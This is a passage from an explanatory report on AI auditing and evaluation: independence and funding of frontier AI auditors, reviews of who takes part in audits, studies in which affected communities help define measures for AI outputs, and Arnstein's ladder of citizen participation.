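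This is a good answer for the lower levels, but the problem remains unsolved for the highest levels, because the information that would convince a determined sceptic is often what the company most needs to protect. Researchers have used special hardware and software to run evaluations in which neither side reveals its secrets to the other, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

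Evaluators also have information to protect. If a company trains a model on an evaluator's private questions, those questions are no longer a fair test. Companies often decline to promise not to train on them.

#### Who pays

An auditor who needs next year's contract has a reason to be lenient with the client. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that payment never depend on the findings, that auditors disclose their financial ties, and that people wait before moving between a company and its auditor. For AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. Insurers might, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk, or an independent body could collect a levy from the whole industry. The paper doesn't choose between these schemes because there is little evidence on which works best.

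It also proposes an official body to inspect auditors and withdraw their credentials, modelled on the one that has overseen American financial auditors since the Enron scandal. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) likewise asks who will audit the AI auditors, though her firm sells accredited AI assurance and could benefit from stricter requirements.

Evaluators' affiliations, as well as money, can raise suspicion. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. The proposed public registers of auditors' affiliations would let readers see and judge such ties for themselves, but would not settle whether an auditor who already fears AI is biased or simply motivated.

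#### Too few experts

Probably only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. Many other experts own shares in the companies or recently worked for them, so strict rules on independence would make the shortage worse. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest barring lead auditors from holding a direct stake in the company, but letting recent employees do narrow technical jobs under supervision if they disclose any shares. They also suggest training academics, accrediting auditors and letting large accounting firms team up with specialists.

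They warn that demanding more audits than qualified people can perform will encourage bad audits. That risk is growing now that leading AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*) and some US states are preparing for audits. The companies could probably find enough auditors for short tests of their models, but finding enough for months of work inside every company would be much harder.

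#### The missing criteria

Auditors also lack detailed, widely accepted criteria for frontier AI, and having more auditors wouldn't solve this problem. Existing laws mostly require a company to have a safety policy but specify little about what it must contain. An auditor may therefore end up checking a company against its own promises, much as EY checked Facebook against Facebook's definitions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to draw on regulations and industry practice as well as the company's policy. They also mention a proposal for governments to set the acceptable level of risk, but don't commit to it.

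### The place of affected people

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, the public's role is mostly to read the final summary. The interviews it describes are with company staff. It says civil society experts may join an audit team, and that the body that inspects auditors should have many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries. A relative of a chatbot user could conceivably get one of those seats, but they are not reserved for people affected by AI.

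The absence of stakeholders matters most for emergent social phenomena. An auditor with conversation logs might see that a man talks to a chatbot for six hours a day, but his sister would know that he has stopped seeing his friends, and might know whether that began before or after he started using the chatbot. Outside evaluators with private access have concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and deception, so social harms have had less attention.

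Brundage and colleagues have a partial defence, because they want other evaluators to examine how people use frontier models in particular settings. If the bank replaced its loan model with a general-purpose one, frontier auditors would examine the company that built the new model, and someone else would have to examine the bank. Applicants who were refused loans could tell the bank's evaluator far more than they could tell an expert on the theft of model weights.

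Some decisions at an AI company affect everyone who later uses its model. Staff may decide how warmly a chatbot should respond to a lonely teenager and when it should suggest talking to someone else. An expert auditor can check whether the model follows that policy, but teenagers and their parents would have useful views on whether the policy is right.

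## Who takes part in AI evaluation today

Nobody keeps a register of who takes part in AI evaluations, so researchers have counted the available evaluation tools and the people involved in published audits, and asked auditors what they do. Technical staff feature much more than affected people in all of these counts, but the counts measure different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

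### Whom the tools address

Kuehnert and colleagues made the most detailed count. They searched two academic search engines for phrases such as "responsible AI auditing", found 1,313 different papers, and added the tools listed in five earlier reviews. They kept tools with concrete instructions, such as questionnaires, software and detailed guides, and discarded statements of principle. They sorted the remaining 226 tools by six stakeholder roles and nine lifecycle stages.

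Only 36.3 percent of the tools, or 82, came with any evidence that their makers had checked whether they were usable or effective. These are the shares of the 82 that address each role:

| Role | Share of validated tools |
|---|---|
| Developers | 78.0% |
| Designers | 53.7% |
| Leaders | 18.3% |
| End-users | 11.0% |
| Affected people | 9.8% |

One tool can address several roles, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. Eight tools address affected people.

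Coverage also varies by stage. Of the validated tools, 59.8 percent cover statistical modelling, 53.7 percent data processing, 51.2 percent validation, 50.0 percent data collection and 47.6 percent testing. Fewer cover problem formulation (32.9 percent), monitoring (26.8 percent) or deployment (23.2 percent). The fewest, 17.1 percent, cover the value proposition stage, when an organisation decides whether to build anything.

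At that earliest stage, there are no validated tools for end-users and only one for affected people, Microsoft's Community Jury, which brings community members into decisions about a technology. Many of the other tools for affected people are for monitoring, such as a browser extension that lets people see who might be targeting them with political adverts. Such tools can help people discover a harm, but usually after it has happened.

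The standard for "validated" was also low, since an invented case study was enough to qualify. Model cards, for instance, qualified with two invented case studies. But the search may have missed some of the tools that affected people use, because it covered only works in English and left out tools that didn't make clear which role or stage they were for. An academic search would probably not find a checklist that a tenants' union wrote for its members.

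### Subjects, users and readers

Even 9.8 percent may overstate how much affected people take part in evaluation. Model cards count as a tool for them because the public can read the finished cards, but those readers had no say in what the developers tested.

Suppose the bank runs a fairness toolkit that compares error rates for city and rural borrowers. The data scientist uses the toolkit, and the head of consumer lending reads the results. The borrowers are the subjects of the evaluation, but they don't take part in it or learn what it found.

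*Putting AI ethics to work* (Ayling and Chapman, 2022), an earlier review of 39 tools from 2017 to 2020, recorded separately who applies each tool and who uses its results. Developers applied roughly three-quarters of the tools, and senior decision-makers were the most common readers of the results. Users of the AI systems applied two tools. Groups that the review calls "voiceless", including refugees, prisoners and data-labelling workers, applied one tool and received the results of two others.

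Ayling and Chapman also compared the tools with environmental impact assessment, which requires public participation. Only five of the 16 AI impact assessments in their sample included a participation process. Kuehnert and colleagues later included the 39 tools from that sample in their own larger review, so the two reviews are not fully independent. Still, the larger review suggests that the pattern continued after 2020.

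Many toolkits tell companies to consult affected people. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong and colleagues (2022) studied 27 toolkits they had found in 2021, 16 of them made by technology companies. They picked the 27 for variety, so the proportions are weak evidence about toolkits in general. Wong and colleagues found frequent calls to engage "stakeholders" or "the community" but almost no guidance on whom to invite or how to involve them. Community Jury, one of the 27, recommends bringing in a neutral researcher to make sure everyone is heard but doesn't explain how to identify who should be invited.

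The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit was one of the few exceptions. Its users are community groups, and it gives them questions to ask policymakers and vendors.

### Whom audits involve

Auditors might involve more people than the published tools suggest. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model to how the parts of an AI system work together and how the system fits its surroundings. Developers had a significant role in 46.6 percent of the documents, domain experts in 44.8 percent, end-users in 39.7 percent and management in 10.3 percent.

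The share for end-users is far above the 11.0 percent in the tool count. One likely reason is that auditors who study a system in a workplace need the people who work there. But nearly two-thirds of the documents propose an audit method instead of applying an existing one, so many of these end-users would take part only if someone carried out the proposal. The document search took place in November 2024, so newer audits are missing.

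Davis and colleagues identified at least ten roles in the documents, from policymakers to outside vendors to robots, but no separate category for people who are affected by a system but don't use it. In one audit of a radiology system, a radiologist and a data scientist were to spend hours together reading every case the AI got wrong. The patients in those cases were subjects of the review but had no role in carrying it out.

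The best evidence on what auditors say comes from an older study, *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). Costanza-Chock and colleagues listed 438 people and 189 organisations connected with AI auditing, surveyed 152 people, 56 of whom had personally worked on an audit, and interviewed leaders in the field.

Nineteen of the 46 auditors who answered the question, or 41 percent, said it was critical to involve the people most at risk of harm. Only two auditors supplied documents showing that they had involved any stakeholders. However, just seven supplied any documentation of their methods, and several said that client confidentiality prevented them from doing so. The two should probably be compared with those seven, which are too few to show how common involvement was.

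The auditors' other answers show a similar but weaker pattern. While 78 percent assessed a system's accuracy, fairness or statistical soundness, 52 percent assessed whether people could report harm or appeal against a decision. About three-quarters said they examined real-world outcomes, but more than a third lacked the access they needed to the system's past or future users, and 42 percent lacked access to reports of harm after deployment.

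Consultation doesn't always change much. An internal audit lead at a social media company described workshops full of sticky notes that led to a few product tweaks, but said of the ideas on the notes, "I've never seen any of that translate into model and into code".

The survey focused on professional auditors and didn't systematically include community-led audits, so it probably understates how much auditing affected people do themselves. Most respondents were in the US, Britain or the EU.

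### Who examines the social effects of general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, there is newer evidence on how much comes from the developers and how much from outsiders. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 sources that appeared afterwards, most of them wholly by third parties. They looked for seven subjects:

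- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- uneven performance between groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

Each report received a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. On bias, for example, a report would get 0 for not mentioning it, 1 for saying "we check for bias", 2 for giving only a test result, and 3 for giving enough detail to interpret the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

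The scores measure how much detail a report gives, so a detailed report of a poor test can still score well. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers gathered their material. They searched for third-party evaluations of these subjects and kept only peer-reviewed papers, but they included developers' release reports even when those covered none of the subjects.

The decline in developers' own reporting is harder to explain away. Their reporting on environmental impact fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023, and their reporting on bias has weakened too. Meta gave detailed bias results for its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. In interviews, one developer said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said companies reported nothing about their environmental impact because they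 didn't want to look bad.

Third parties can't fill every gap that developers leave. Only 8 percent of developers' reports mentioned data and moderation work, and third parties hardly covered it either, because they don't know how many labellers a company used or in which countries. The labellers could tell an evaluator a good deal about their pay and conditions. One interviewee from a non-profit developer wanted ways for people without technical training to "translate their experiences" into evaluations.

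More third-party evaluation doesn't necessarily mean more participation by affected people. The third-party sources are mostly research papers and leaderboards, and Reuel and colleagues didn't count how many of the researchers had consulted anyone affected. They warn that evaluations without such input may build in researchers' assumptions about what counts as harm. Third-party evaluators also prefer famous models. They gave the most attention to American models, followed by Chinese ones, and left models with fewer users largely unexamined.

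### Regions with almost no published audits

In much of the world, few people take part in AI evaluation because there are hardly any audits. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) searched for published second- and third-party evaluations of deployed AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty from the past decade, and between ten and fifteen on their strictest definition. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Britain, by comparison, had 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024.

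The audits in the count are concentrated in a few countries. The three academic audits from South Asia all examined commercial face- or speech-recognition services in India. The count includes no fully published audits for Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. It could easily have missed audits that appeared only in a local language or on a ministry's website, but there would have to be a great many of them to change this geographic pattern.

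The count also excludes audits that were finished but withheld. In March 2020 Eticas, the auditing organisation behind the paper, delivered an audit of a Latin American child-welfare system that scores 3.9 million children. The system was supposed to find children whose rights were at risk. Instead, it predicted which children would enter a protection programme that separated them from their families, because the developers had found they could predict this outcome best.

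At the threshold for raising an alert, the model missed about one in four of the children who were later separated. It also gave foreign children lower risk scores than citizens, in a country where many migrant children lack the identity number needed to appear in the records. The institutions that commissioned the audit never released it, so the families could not even read it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the findings without naming the country.

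Eticas published its 2021 audit of Robot Laura, a system that predicts which Brazilian hospital patients will deteriorate. The auditors interviewed developers and clinical staff and analysed 2,874 hospital records. Among patients aged 18 to 39 whom the system flagged, the prediction was right for 68 percent of the men but only 39 percent of the women. The system also missed too many of the women in that age group who deteriorated. The auditors recommended warning hospital staff and publishing error margins for staff and patients. Patients were subjects of the audit and could read its results, but the auditors did not interview them.

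The authors have a stake in the argument. They want funders to require independent audits, which Eticas carries out, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. That is a reason to look closely at their claim that the shortage exists because nobody pays for audits.

### Why affected people are largely absent

#### Tools made for programmers

Wong and colleagues point out that many toolkits plug into software for building models, such as Amazon's SageMaker or Google's TensorFlow. A person who can't train a model can't do much with them. The measures also tend to suit developers. Davis and colleagues cite a finding that more than 57 percent of responsible-AI measures assess the model and only 3 percent assess the whole system. An applicant refused by a bank has little to add to a calculation of its error rates, but could explain what happened when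 she phoned to ask for a reason.

Tools can't fully explain why auditors leave out affected people. In the 2022 survey, only 7 percent of auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools, and most had built their own. Auditors who design their own methods could include affected people if they wanted to and had the means.

#### Rules about numbers

Companies tend to assess the groups named in law. Auditors in the survey reported checking many kinds of group, but age, race or ethnicity, and sex were the only protected categories that more than half selected. When asked about transgender and intersex people, the chief science officer of the hiring-software company pymetrics said that the law didn't require the company's clients to assess very small groups, and that small samples were also a real problem.

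Galdon Clavell and Magaard use New York's Local Law 144 as an example of a rule that measures what is easy to measure. An employer can meet its audit requirement with a table of impact ratios, without speaking to any rejected applicants. If a rule required those conversations, employers might well hold them. One developer interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or "if regulation forces us".

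#### Money and reluctance

The surveyed auditors named cost and companies' unwillingness to be audited as their two biggest barriers. Several interviewees said company lawyers would rather not know about a bias, because knowing could create liability. Involving affected people adds to the cost, since they have to be recruited and probably paid. Kuehnert and colleagues cite research in which end-users needed financial incentives to take part in audits.

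Galdon Clavell and Magaard disagree that cost explains the shortage. Their audits needed only small teams and modest budgets, and they think more people would learn to do the work if someone paid for it. They admit that the work is cheap for them partly because they have already done several hundred audits and assessments. An audit would cost a newcomer more. But the two accounts are compatible, because even a cheap audit won't happen if nobody has to commission it. All the work Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe took place because a development bank or agency chose to fund it.

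#### Access

An earlier study of audit tools, *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), calls limited access to information a fundamental barrier to comprehensive audits. In the 2022 survey, 58 percent of contractors and half of independent auditors lacked necessary access to data or to the technical side of the system, while no internal auditors did. Independent auditors were much freer to publish their findings, but they often had less information to work from.

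Evaluators need access to people as well as data. To interview refused applicants, an evaluator would have to ask the bank to pass on an invitation or find the applicants another way, perhaps through the debt-advice charity.

A charity or human rights group can start an evaluation with people who already say that a system has harmed them, but it may be unable to examine the system itself. Amnesty International tried to audit software that the Indian state of Telangana uses to link people's records across government databases. It was refused access, and in 2024 it published its proposed method and human rights findings instead.

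## Letting affected people decide what is measured

Affected people who take part in evaluations today mostly supply data or answer questions that someone else wrote. A few research groups have instead involved them while evaluators are still deciding what to measure. *AI Measurement as a Stakeholder-Engaged Design Practice*, a 2025 tutorial at FAccT, a research conference on fairness in computing, described such efforts as just beginning, but researchers have since published several trials with real participants.

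### How a concern becomes a measure

Suppose the bank starts using a language model to write its refusal letters, and applicants complain that the letters are condescending. Nobody can measure condescension as directly as the length of a letter. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend treating such concepts as social scientists treat democracy or ideology, by writing an explicit definition before building a test. At the bank, the work might go like this:

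| Step | At the bank | What affected people could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Name the concept | Condescension in refusal letters | Whether this matters more than, say, slow replies |
| Define it | A letter is condescending if it assumes that the applicant manages money badly | What the definition includes and leaves out |
| Build a rubric or test | Yes/no questions, such as "Does the letter tell the applicant to make a budget?" | Who answers the questions and how to combine the answers |
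| Score the outputs | A person or another model answers the questions for 300 letters | Which letters to include |
| Check validity | Analysts see whether letters with bad scores also draw more complaints | Whether the scores fit their own reading of the letters |

Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. Wallach and colleagues think people without technical training can contribute most easily to defining what is measured, because they can read and dispute a definition without understanding code. They criticise AI researchers for often skipping this step. For example, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two well-known tests of stereotyping, relied on a loose definition and left paid online workers to decide whether a factually true generalisation about a group was a stereotype.

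Affected people have a weaker role if they only rate outputs on dimensions that researchers chose. The bank might ask refused applicants to score each letter for clarity, politeness and grammar. A letter that tells a nurse with one missed payment to "try making a budget" could get full marks on all three. The applicants would notice the insult but couldn't record it on the form, and the bank could still say that they had rated its letters highly. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) cites research whose definition of participation would exclude this kind of rating.

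### Why participation might improve a measure

The main argument for involving affected people is that they know parts of a concept that researchers miss. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a measure of demeaning text that counts comparisons of people to animals, objects or diseases. A disabled person might point out that the measure misses text calling disabled people "inspirational", which is insulting even though it looks like praise.

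Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026), in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, tried this with an existing definition of "erasure". Roughly, it covers speech that disempowers social groups by treating people as more alike than they are, for instance by lumping groups together or denying that a group has suffered. In six workshops in New York, 23 people gave their own examples, sorted other people's examples and then criticised the definition.

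They mostly agreed with it but found gaps. One was the failure to credit a group for what it created, as when a company repackages mahjong for white customers as an original product. Another was erasure that appears only across many outputs. If a model writes about a heterosexual couple every time someone asks for a love story, a test that scores one story at a time will not detect the erasure.

Nguyen and colleagues also argue that participation makes a measure more legitimate, because the people it concerns had a say in it. Legitimacy is separate from validity. A good linguist working alone might have spotted the mahjong problem, which would have made the definition more valid without giving those people a say. In these workshops, though, the researchers kept the final decision on the definition. They also did not build a test, so they couldn't show that the participants' changes lead to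 better measurements.

### Rubrics for images of cultural objects

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) continued the process through to automated scoring in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*. They worked with ten people in Britain who are blind or have low vision, and with nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, both Indian states. Researchers from each community picked two objects important to its culture, and the group discussed them.

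In online workshops, participants considered AI-generated images and real photographs of each object, with spoken descriptions for those who needed them. They said whether each image could represent the object to the public, then listed what a good image must show. The researchers condensed the answers into rubrics of five to ten yes/no criteria, and an image passed only if it met all of them. For instance, a guide cane in an image had to have white sections and a tip at the bottom, and couldn't look like a wooden walking stick or a candy cane.

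The researchers also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, overlapped heavily with the community's. For the braille notetaker, a device for writing and reading by touch, it required a display for visual feedback, so an accurate picture of a notetaker without a screen would fail. Its rubric for the mridangam, a South Indian drum, omitted the black circle on the drumhead that gives the drum its tone, so a picture of a drum without one could pass. Johnson and colleagues compared the criteria rather than verdicts on a shared set of images, so they did not measure how often the two kinds of rubric would disagree.

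Participants also contributed preferences that a model couldn't look up. Notetaker devices come with either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, but the blind participants wanted images to show the braille keyboard, partly because they wanted more public investment in accessible technology.

To see whether scoring could be automated, the researchers gave the community rubrics to GPT-4o and had it judge 50 new images of each object. A member of the research team judged the same images by hand. The two agreed on 78 to 88 percent of the images, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because so few images were any good. The last column below gives the agreement that a judge would reach by rejecting every image:

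| Object | Passed by hand | Passed by GPT-4o | Agreement | Agreement if all rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

Rejecting every image would match or beat GPT-4o on five of the six objects, but would find no acceptable ones. GPT-4o recognised 87 percent of the acceptable sarees, but only 22 percent of the acceptable Pallanguzhi boards.

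GPT-4o's accuracy also varied by criterion. It agreed with the human judge 98 percent of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39 percent of the time on whether the braille was arranged correctly. Many of the criteria it judged badly were very important to participants. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and a newer model might do better, but an evaluator would still need to check its accuracy on each criterion.

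### Scorers trained on a community's ratings

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* uses no written criteria. Its researchers worked with three organisations representing blind people in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and people with dwarfism in the United States. Each organisation had already collected 400 photographs, each with a description, showing how its members want to be seen.

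The researchers used a sample of these descriptions to generate about 300 new images per organisation. One leader from each organisation rated the images from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a small model, which they called a community scorer, to predict that leader's ratings.

Leaders gave each image a single overall rating because they found it hard to score separate dimensions consistently. The leader of the Kenyan blindness organisation would rate an image highly if it showed a blind learner using a device hands-on in an inclusive Kenyan classroom, even if the device was slightly wrong. An inaccurately depicted notetaker would fail the all-or-nothing rubric of Johnson and colleagues. Both verdicts could be reasonable, because the rubric measures whether an object is depicted correctly, while the leader was judging how a whole scene portrays people.

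The leaders then rated another 90 to 120 images, and the researchers used these ratings to compare the scorers with standard automated measures. They reported Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two raters agree on the order of images. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.50 means the raters agree on the order of 75 percent of pairs, and a tau of 0 means they agree on half, as they would by chance.

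| Measure | Blind people, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LLaVAScore, in which a model rates how well an image fits its description | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| CLIPScore, a widely used measure of the same thing | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| The scorer's underlying model without the leader's ratings | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |

The rankings from CLIPScore and from a general-purpose model that hadn't learned from the leaders' views bore little relation to those views. The scorers clearly beat the general-purpose model, but their lead over LLaVAScore was not statistically significant for any of the three communities after correction for multiple comparisons.

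The researchers also tested the scorers as filters. The untrained model let through 95 to 100 percent of the images that leaders had rated as bad. The community scorers still let through 20 to 50 percent of them, while keeping 69 to 90 percent of the good ones.

A scorer can't be expected to match a leader perfectly, since people don't always give the same rating twice. When the leader of the Kenyan blindness organisation rated some images again six months later, agreement between the two sets of ratings was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between that leader and the scorer was only 0.24, so the scorer has plenty of room to improve.

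### Students check the labels on their own talk

In both image studies, participants could influence the measure before anyone automated it. In *When Youth Enter The Chat*, Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues (2026) instead asked students whether a finished measure described them correctly. The researchers used the language model GPT-5.1 to label what students say in maths lessons as, for example, "question", "claim" or "off-task". They checked the model against six educators' labels for more than 41,000 utterances. One of the researchers then met with four eighth-grade students and showed them how GPT-5.1 had labelled their own conversations.

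The students agreed with most of the labels. Ximena objected to the off-task label on "Math pisses me off", which she had said while struggling with a division problem. "I was talking about math but not in a good way", she said. When Diego counted aloud, "Sixty. Seventy.", GPT-5.1 labelled it a claim, but he said a claim means saying that something is the answer. He had also told a classmate that he felt the answer was 28 "for some reason", which GPT-5.1 labelled as both a claim and a disagreement. Diego said he was only guessing and asked whether there was no label for that ("There's no guess?").

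A better model might fix the counting error, since the educators' definition of a claim already excludes counting. No model could have labelled the guess correctly, because the educators hadn't created a label for guesses. Ximena's complaint was about the definition of maths talk, and the usual accuracy check wouldn't have revealed it, because that check treats the educators' labels as correct. It produces an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The F1 score for off-task talk rose from 0.76 to 0.82 after the researchers revised the definitions and corrected inconsistent labels. GPT-5.1 then matched the adults more closely, but the adults could still be wrong about what counts as working on maths.

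A student has a motive to deny being off task, so Ximena's opinion shouldn't automatically take priority. But Diego gained nothing by calling his remark a guess. With four students from one classroom, the study can illustrate kinds of disagreement but can't show how common they are.

The researchers did not rebuild the labels around the students' views and then test an automated version. Adding a label for guesses would be easy, but the model would still miss some of what students meant because it reads only transcripts, which leave out tone of voice and gestures. Santos-Deonizio and colleagues also accept that the students should have helped write the definitions.

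### From concerns to a test plan

A school that is deciding whether to adopt a chatbot needs more than one rubric. It has to turn several people's worries into a programme of tests. *CIRCLE* sets out six stages for doing this, whose initials make up its name, and illustrates them with an invented school:

1. **Contextualize.** Teachers, school leaders and community members say what worries them. The evaluators give one worry the name "over-reliance" and define it as deferring one's own judgement to the chatbot.
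2. **Identify.** The evaluators decide what evidence would reveal over-reliance and plan how to collect it.
3. **Represent.** Teachers from different schools, with different amounts of AI experience, try the chatbot in realistic conditions.
4. **Compare.** Analysts count how often teachers check quizzes that the chatbot wrote, and set this beside chat transcripts and students' results.
5. **Learn.** Participants and other stakeholders discuss what the findings mean for the school.
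6. **Extend.** The school keeps monitoring, and revises its definitions when classroom practice changes.

Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, describe the first stage in more detail. This stage produces a "context brief", which links each concern to a named concept and to signs that an evaluator could observe. Their invented example is a publicly owned rail operator that plans to use AI to rank job applicants. One concern is that staff will rely on the tool too much. According to the brief, this could happen because busy recruiters may simply trust the candidates at the top of the list. Evaluators therefore need to find out how often recruiters override the ranking and whether anyone records these overrides, which they can't learn by testing the model alone.

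Affected people have less control in this process than in the image studies. Evaluators group and filter the concerns, so a person may raise one but have no say in whether it is kept. In the rail example, the job applicants are listed as stakeholders, but the planned interviews are with HR staff, hiring managers and senior leaders. Holmes and colleagues also allow a language model to represent stakeholders when direct contact is difficult, although they warn that it will usually miss informal workarounds and time pressure. They acknowledge that the method still needs trials in real organisations.

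### Disagreement and translation

Members of a community don't all agree. The participants in the study by Johnson and colleagues disagreed on a third of the workshop images. When they were divided over a criterion, such as whether a guide cane could have red reflective tape, the researchers left it out. The resulting rubric is easier to defend, but it may omit something that a minority cares about deeply. Johnson and colleagues accept that leaving out disputed criteria can reproduce dominant views. They suggest further deliberation, or measures that allow more than one right answer.

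The organisations behind the community scorers settled their disagreements before anyone rated an image. In Kenya, the blindness organisation held a workshop with 16 people and consulted more than 50 members over three months. The researchers argue that this gave its leader the authority to rate images on the community's behalf. They may well be right, but the scores do not record the views of members who lost an argument during those months.

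Researchers also translate people's views into measurements. Johnson and colleagues wrote the final criteria and applied them by hand. The scorer study criticises this reliance on researchers because it makes the method hard to extend to many communities, but its own researchers wrote the test prompts and designed the training. Training a model on ratings also creates a new problem, because a blind person can read the criterion "no curved handles" and object to it, but can't tell why a scorer gave an image 2 out of 5. The study's researchers respond that people perceive representation as a whole and that a checklist would break it up. The photographs can at least be inspected, though they don't show which features the scorer learned to reward.

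### Cost and exposure to offensive material

Training each scorer took less than three and a half hours on a single processor, but each organisation committed three to four months. Johnson and colleagues say a developer would have to deal with thousands of communities, and that their method isn't feasible on that scale. They propose having a few community members check a rubric that a model has written, and holding full workshops only if the rubric turns out to be badly wrong.

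*CIRCLE* recommends shared libraries of concepts and measures, which would save money. But a school that borrows a definition of over-reliance hasn't let its own teachers and students write one. The workshops on erasure give a reason to be careful about this, because Nguyen and colleagues found that people who were shown a finished definition tended to say it looked reasonable. They advise asking people for their own examples first, and later asking directly what the definition leaves out.

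Johnson and colleagues paid British participants £75 and Indian participants 500 rupees, which was less than £5. They warn that this kind of research can exploit people if researchers don't pay them adequately.

Participation can also be unpleasant, because the people best able to recognise an insult are often those it hurts. Nguyen and colleagues warned participants about offensive language, offered breaks and held a debriefing after each workshop. The scorer team removed the worst images, such as blind people wearing blindfolds and people with dwarfism drawn as elves, before the leaders saw them. This spared the leaders, but it also left researchers to decide what was offensive and gave the scorers few of the worst images to learn from. The team says the scorers are not validated for detecting extreme harms.

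### Whether anyone uses the measure

Johnson and colleagues want researchers to tell participants from the start that they may never see better images in any product. The disability organisations have a little leverage because they control who can use their photographs, but they can't make a developer adopt their scorer. Similarly, Amsterdam's Participation Council persuaded the city to drop age from its welfare model but couldn't persuade it to abandon the model itself.

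Nguyen and colleagues suggest that stakeholders could also help decide how organisations use the measurements, including whether to release a system at all. This would give stakeholders much more power than defining a concept does, and a role closer to a juror's. Without that power, refused applicants could define a condescending letter for the bank, but the bank could still decide that it was acceptable for a third of its letters to be condescending by that definition.

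## Affected people as auditors, jurors and representatives

How much power affected people have in an evaluation depends on what the organisation must do when they object. Americans argued about the same question in city planning in the 1960s, when cities were rebuilding poor districts with federal money and officials called almost any contact with residents "participation". Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for one of the federal programmes. Her *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranked these kinds of contact by how much say they gave residents in the final plan.

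### Arnstein's ladder

The ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, involve no real participation. In manipulation, officials put residents on a rubber-stamp committee to win their support. In therapy, officials treat a complaint as a fault in the person complaining. Arnstein's example is a father whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent them home. When he complained to a local agency, its board invited him to childcare sessions.

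Arnstein classed the next three rungs (informing, consultation and placation) as tokenism. People on these rungs can get information and give their views, and under placation they can formally advise, but officials still decide. Citizens have real power only on the top three rungs. In partnership they negotiate with officials, under delegated power they hold most of the votes, and under citizen control they run the programme.

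Arnstein warned that a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs, and that neither officials nor residents are a united group. The ladder also leaves out what keeps people on the low rungs, such as officials' racism or a community group's lack of money and knowledge.

*The Right to AI* (2025) says that most AI practice at best informs or consults people. *The urban right to AI* (2026) classes user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports as tokenism, the middle level of participation, unless people also have an enforceable right to influence the result.

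These are the main ways of involving affected people in evaluating AI, in rough order of the power they give:

| Method | Who takes part | When | What they see | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | People the organisation invites | Any stage, often only once | A presentation or questionnaire | Usually nothing |
| Jury or panel | People drawn by lot, or members of affected groups | Usually before launch | Evidence and witnesses | At most, the organisation replies |
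| User-led audit | Volunteers who use the system or work under it | After launch | Their own data and the system's outputs | Nothing, unless a court, regulator or legislature acts |
| Public red teaming | Anyone who signs up | Around launch | The running system | The company fixes what it accepts as a fault |
| Standing representatives | People an agency recruits and trains | Throughout purchasing or rule-making | Draft requirements and test plans | Officials hear their advice |
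| Veto | A body that a law or contract names | Before purchase or release | Whatever the law or contract entitles it to | The organisation needs its approval to go ahead |

User-led audits fit the ladder awkwardly, because the users can control the whole audit and still have no power over the system.

### Consultations, juries and panels

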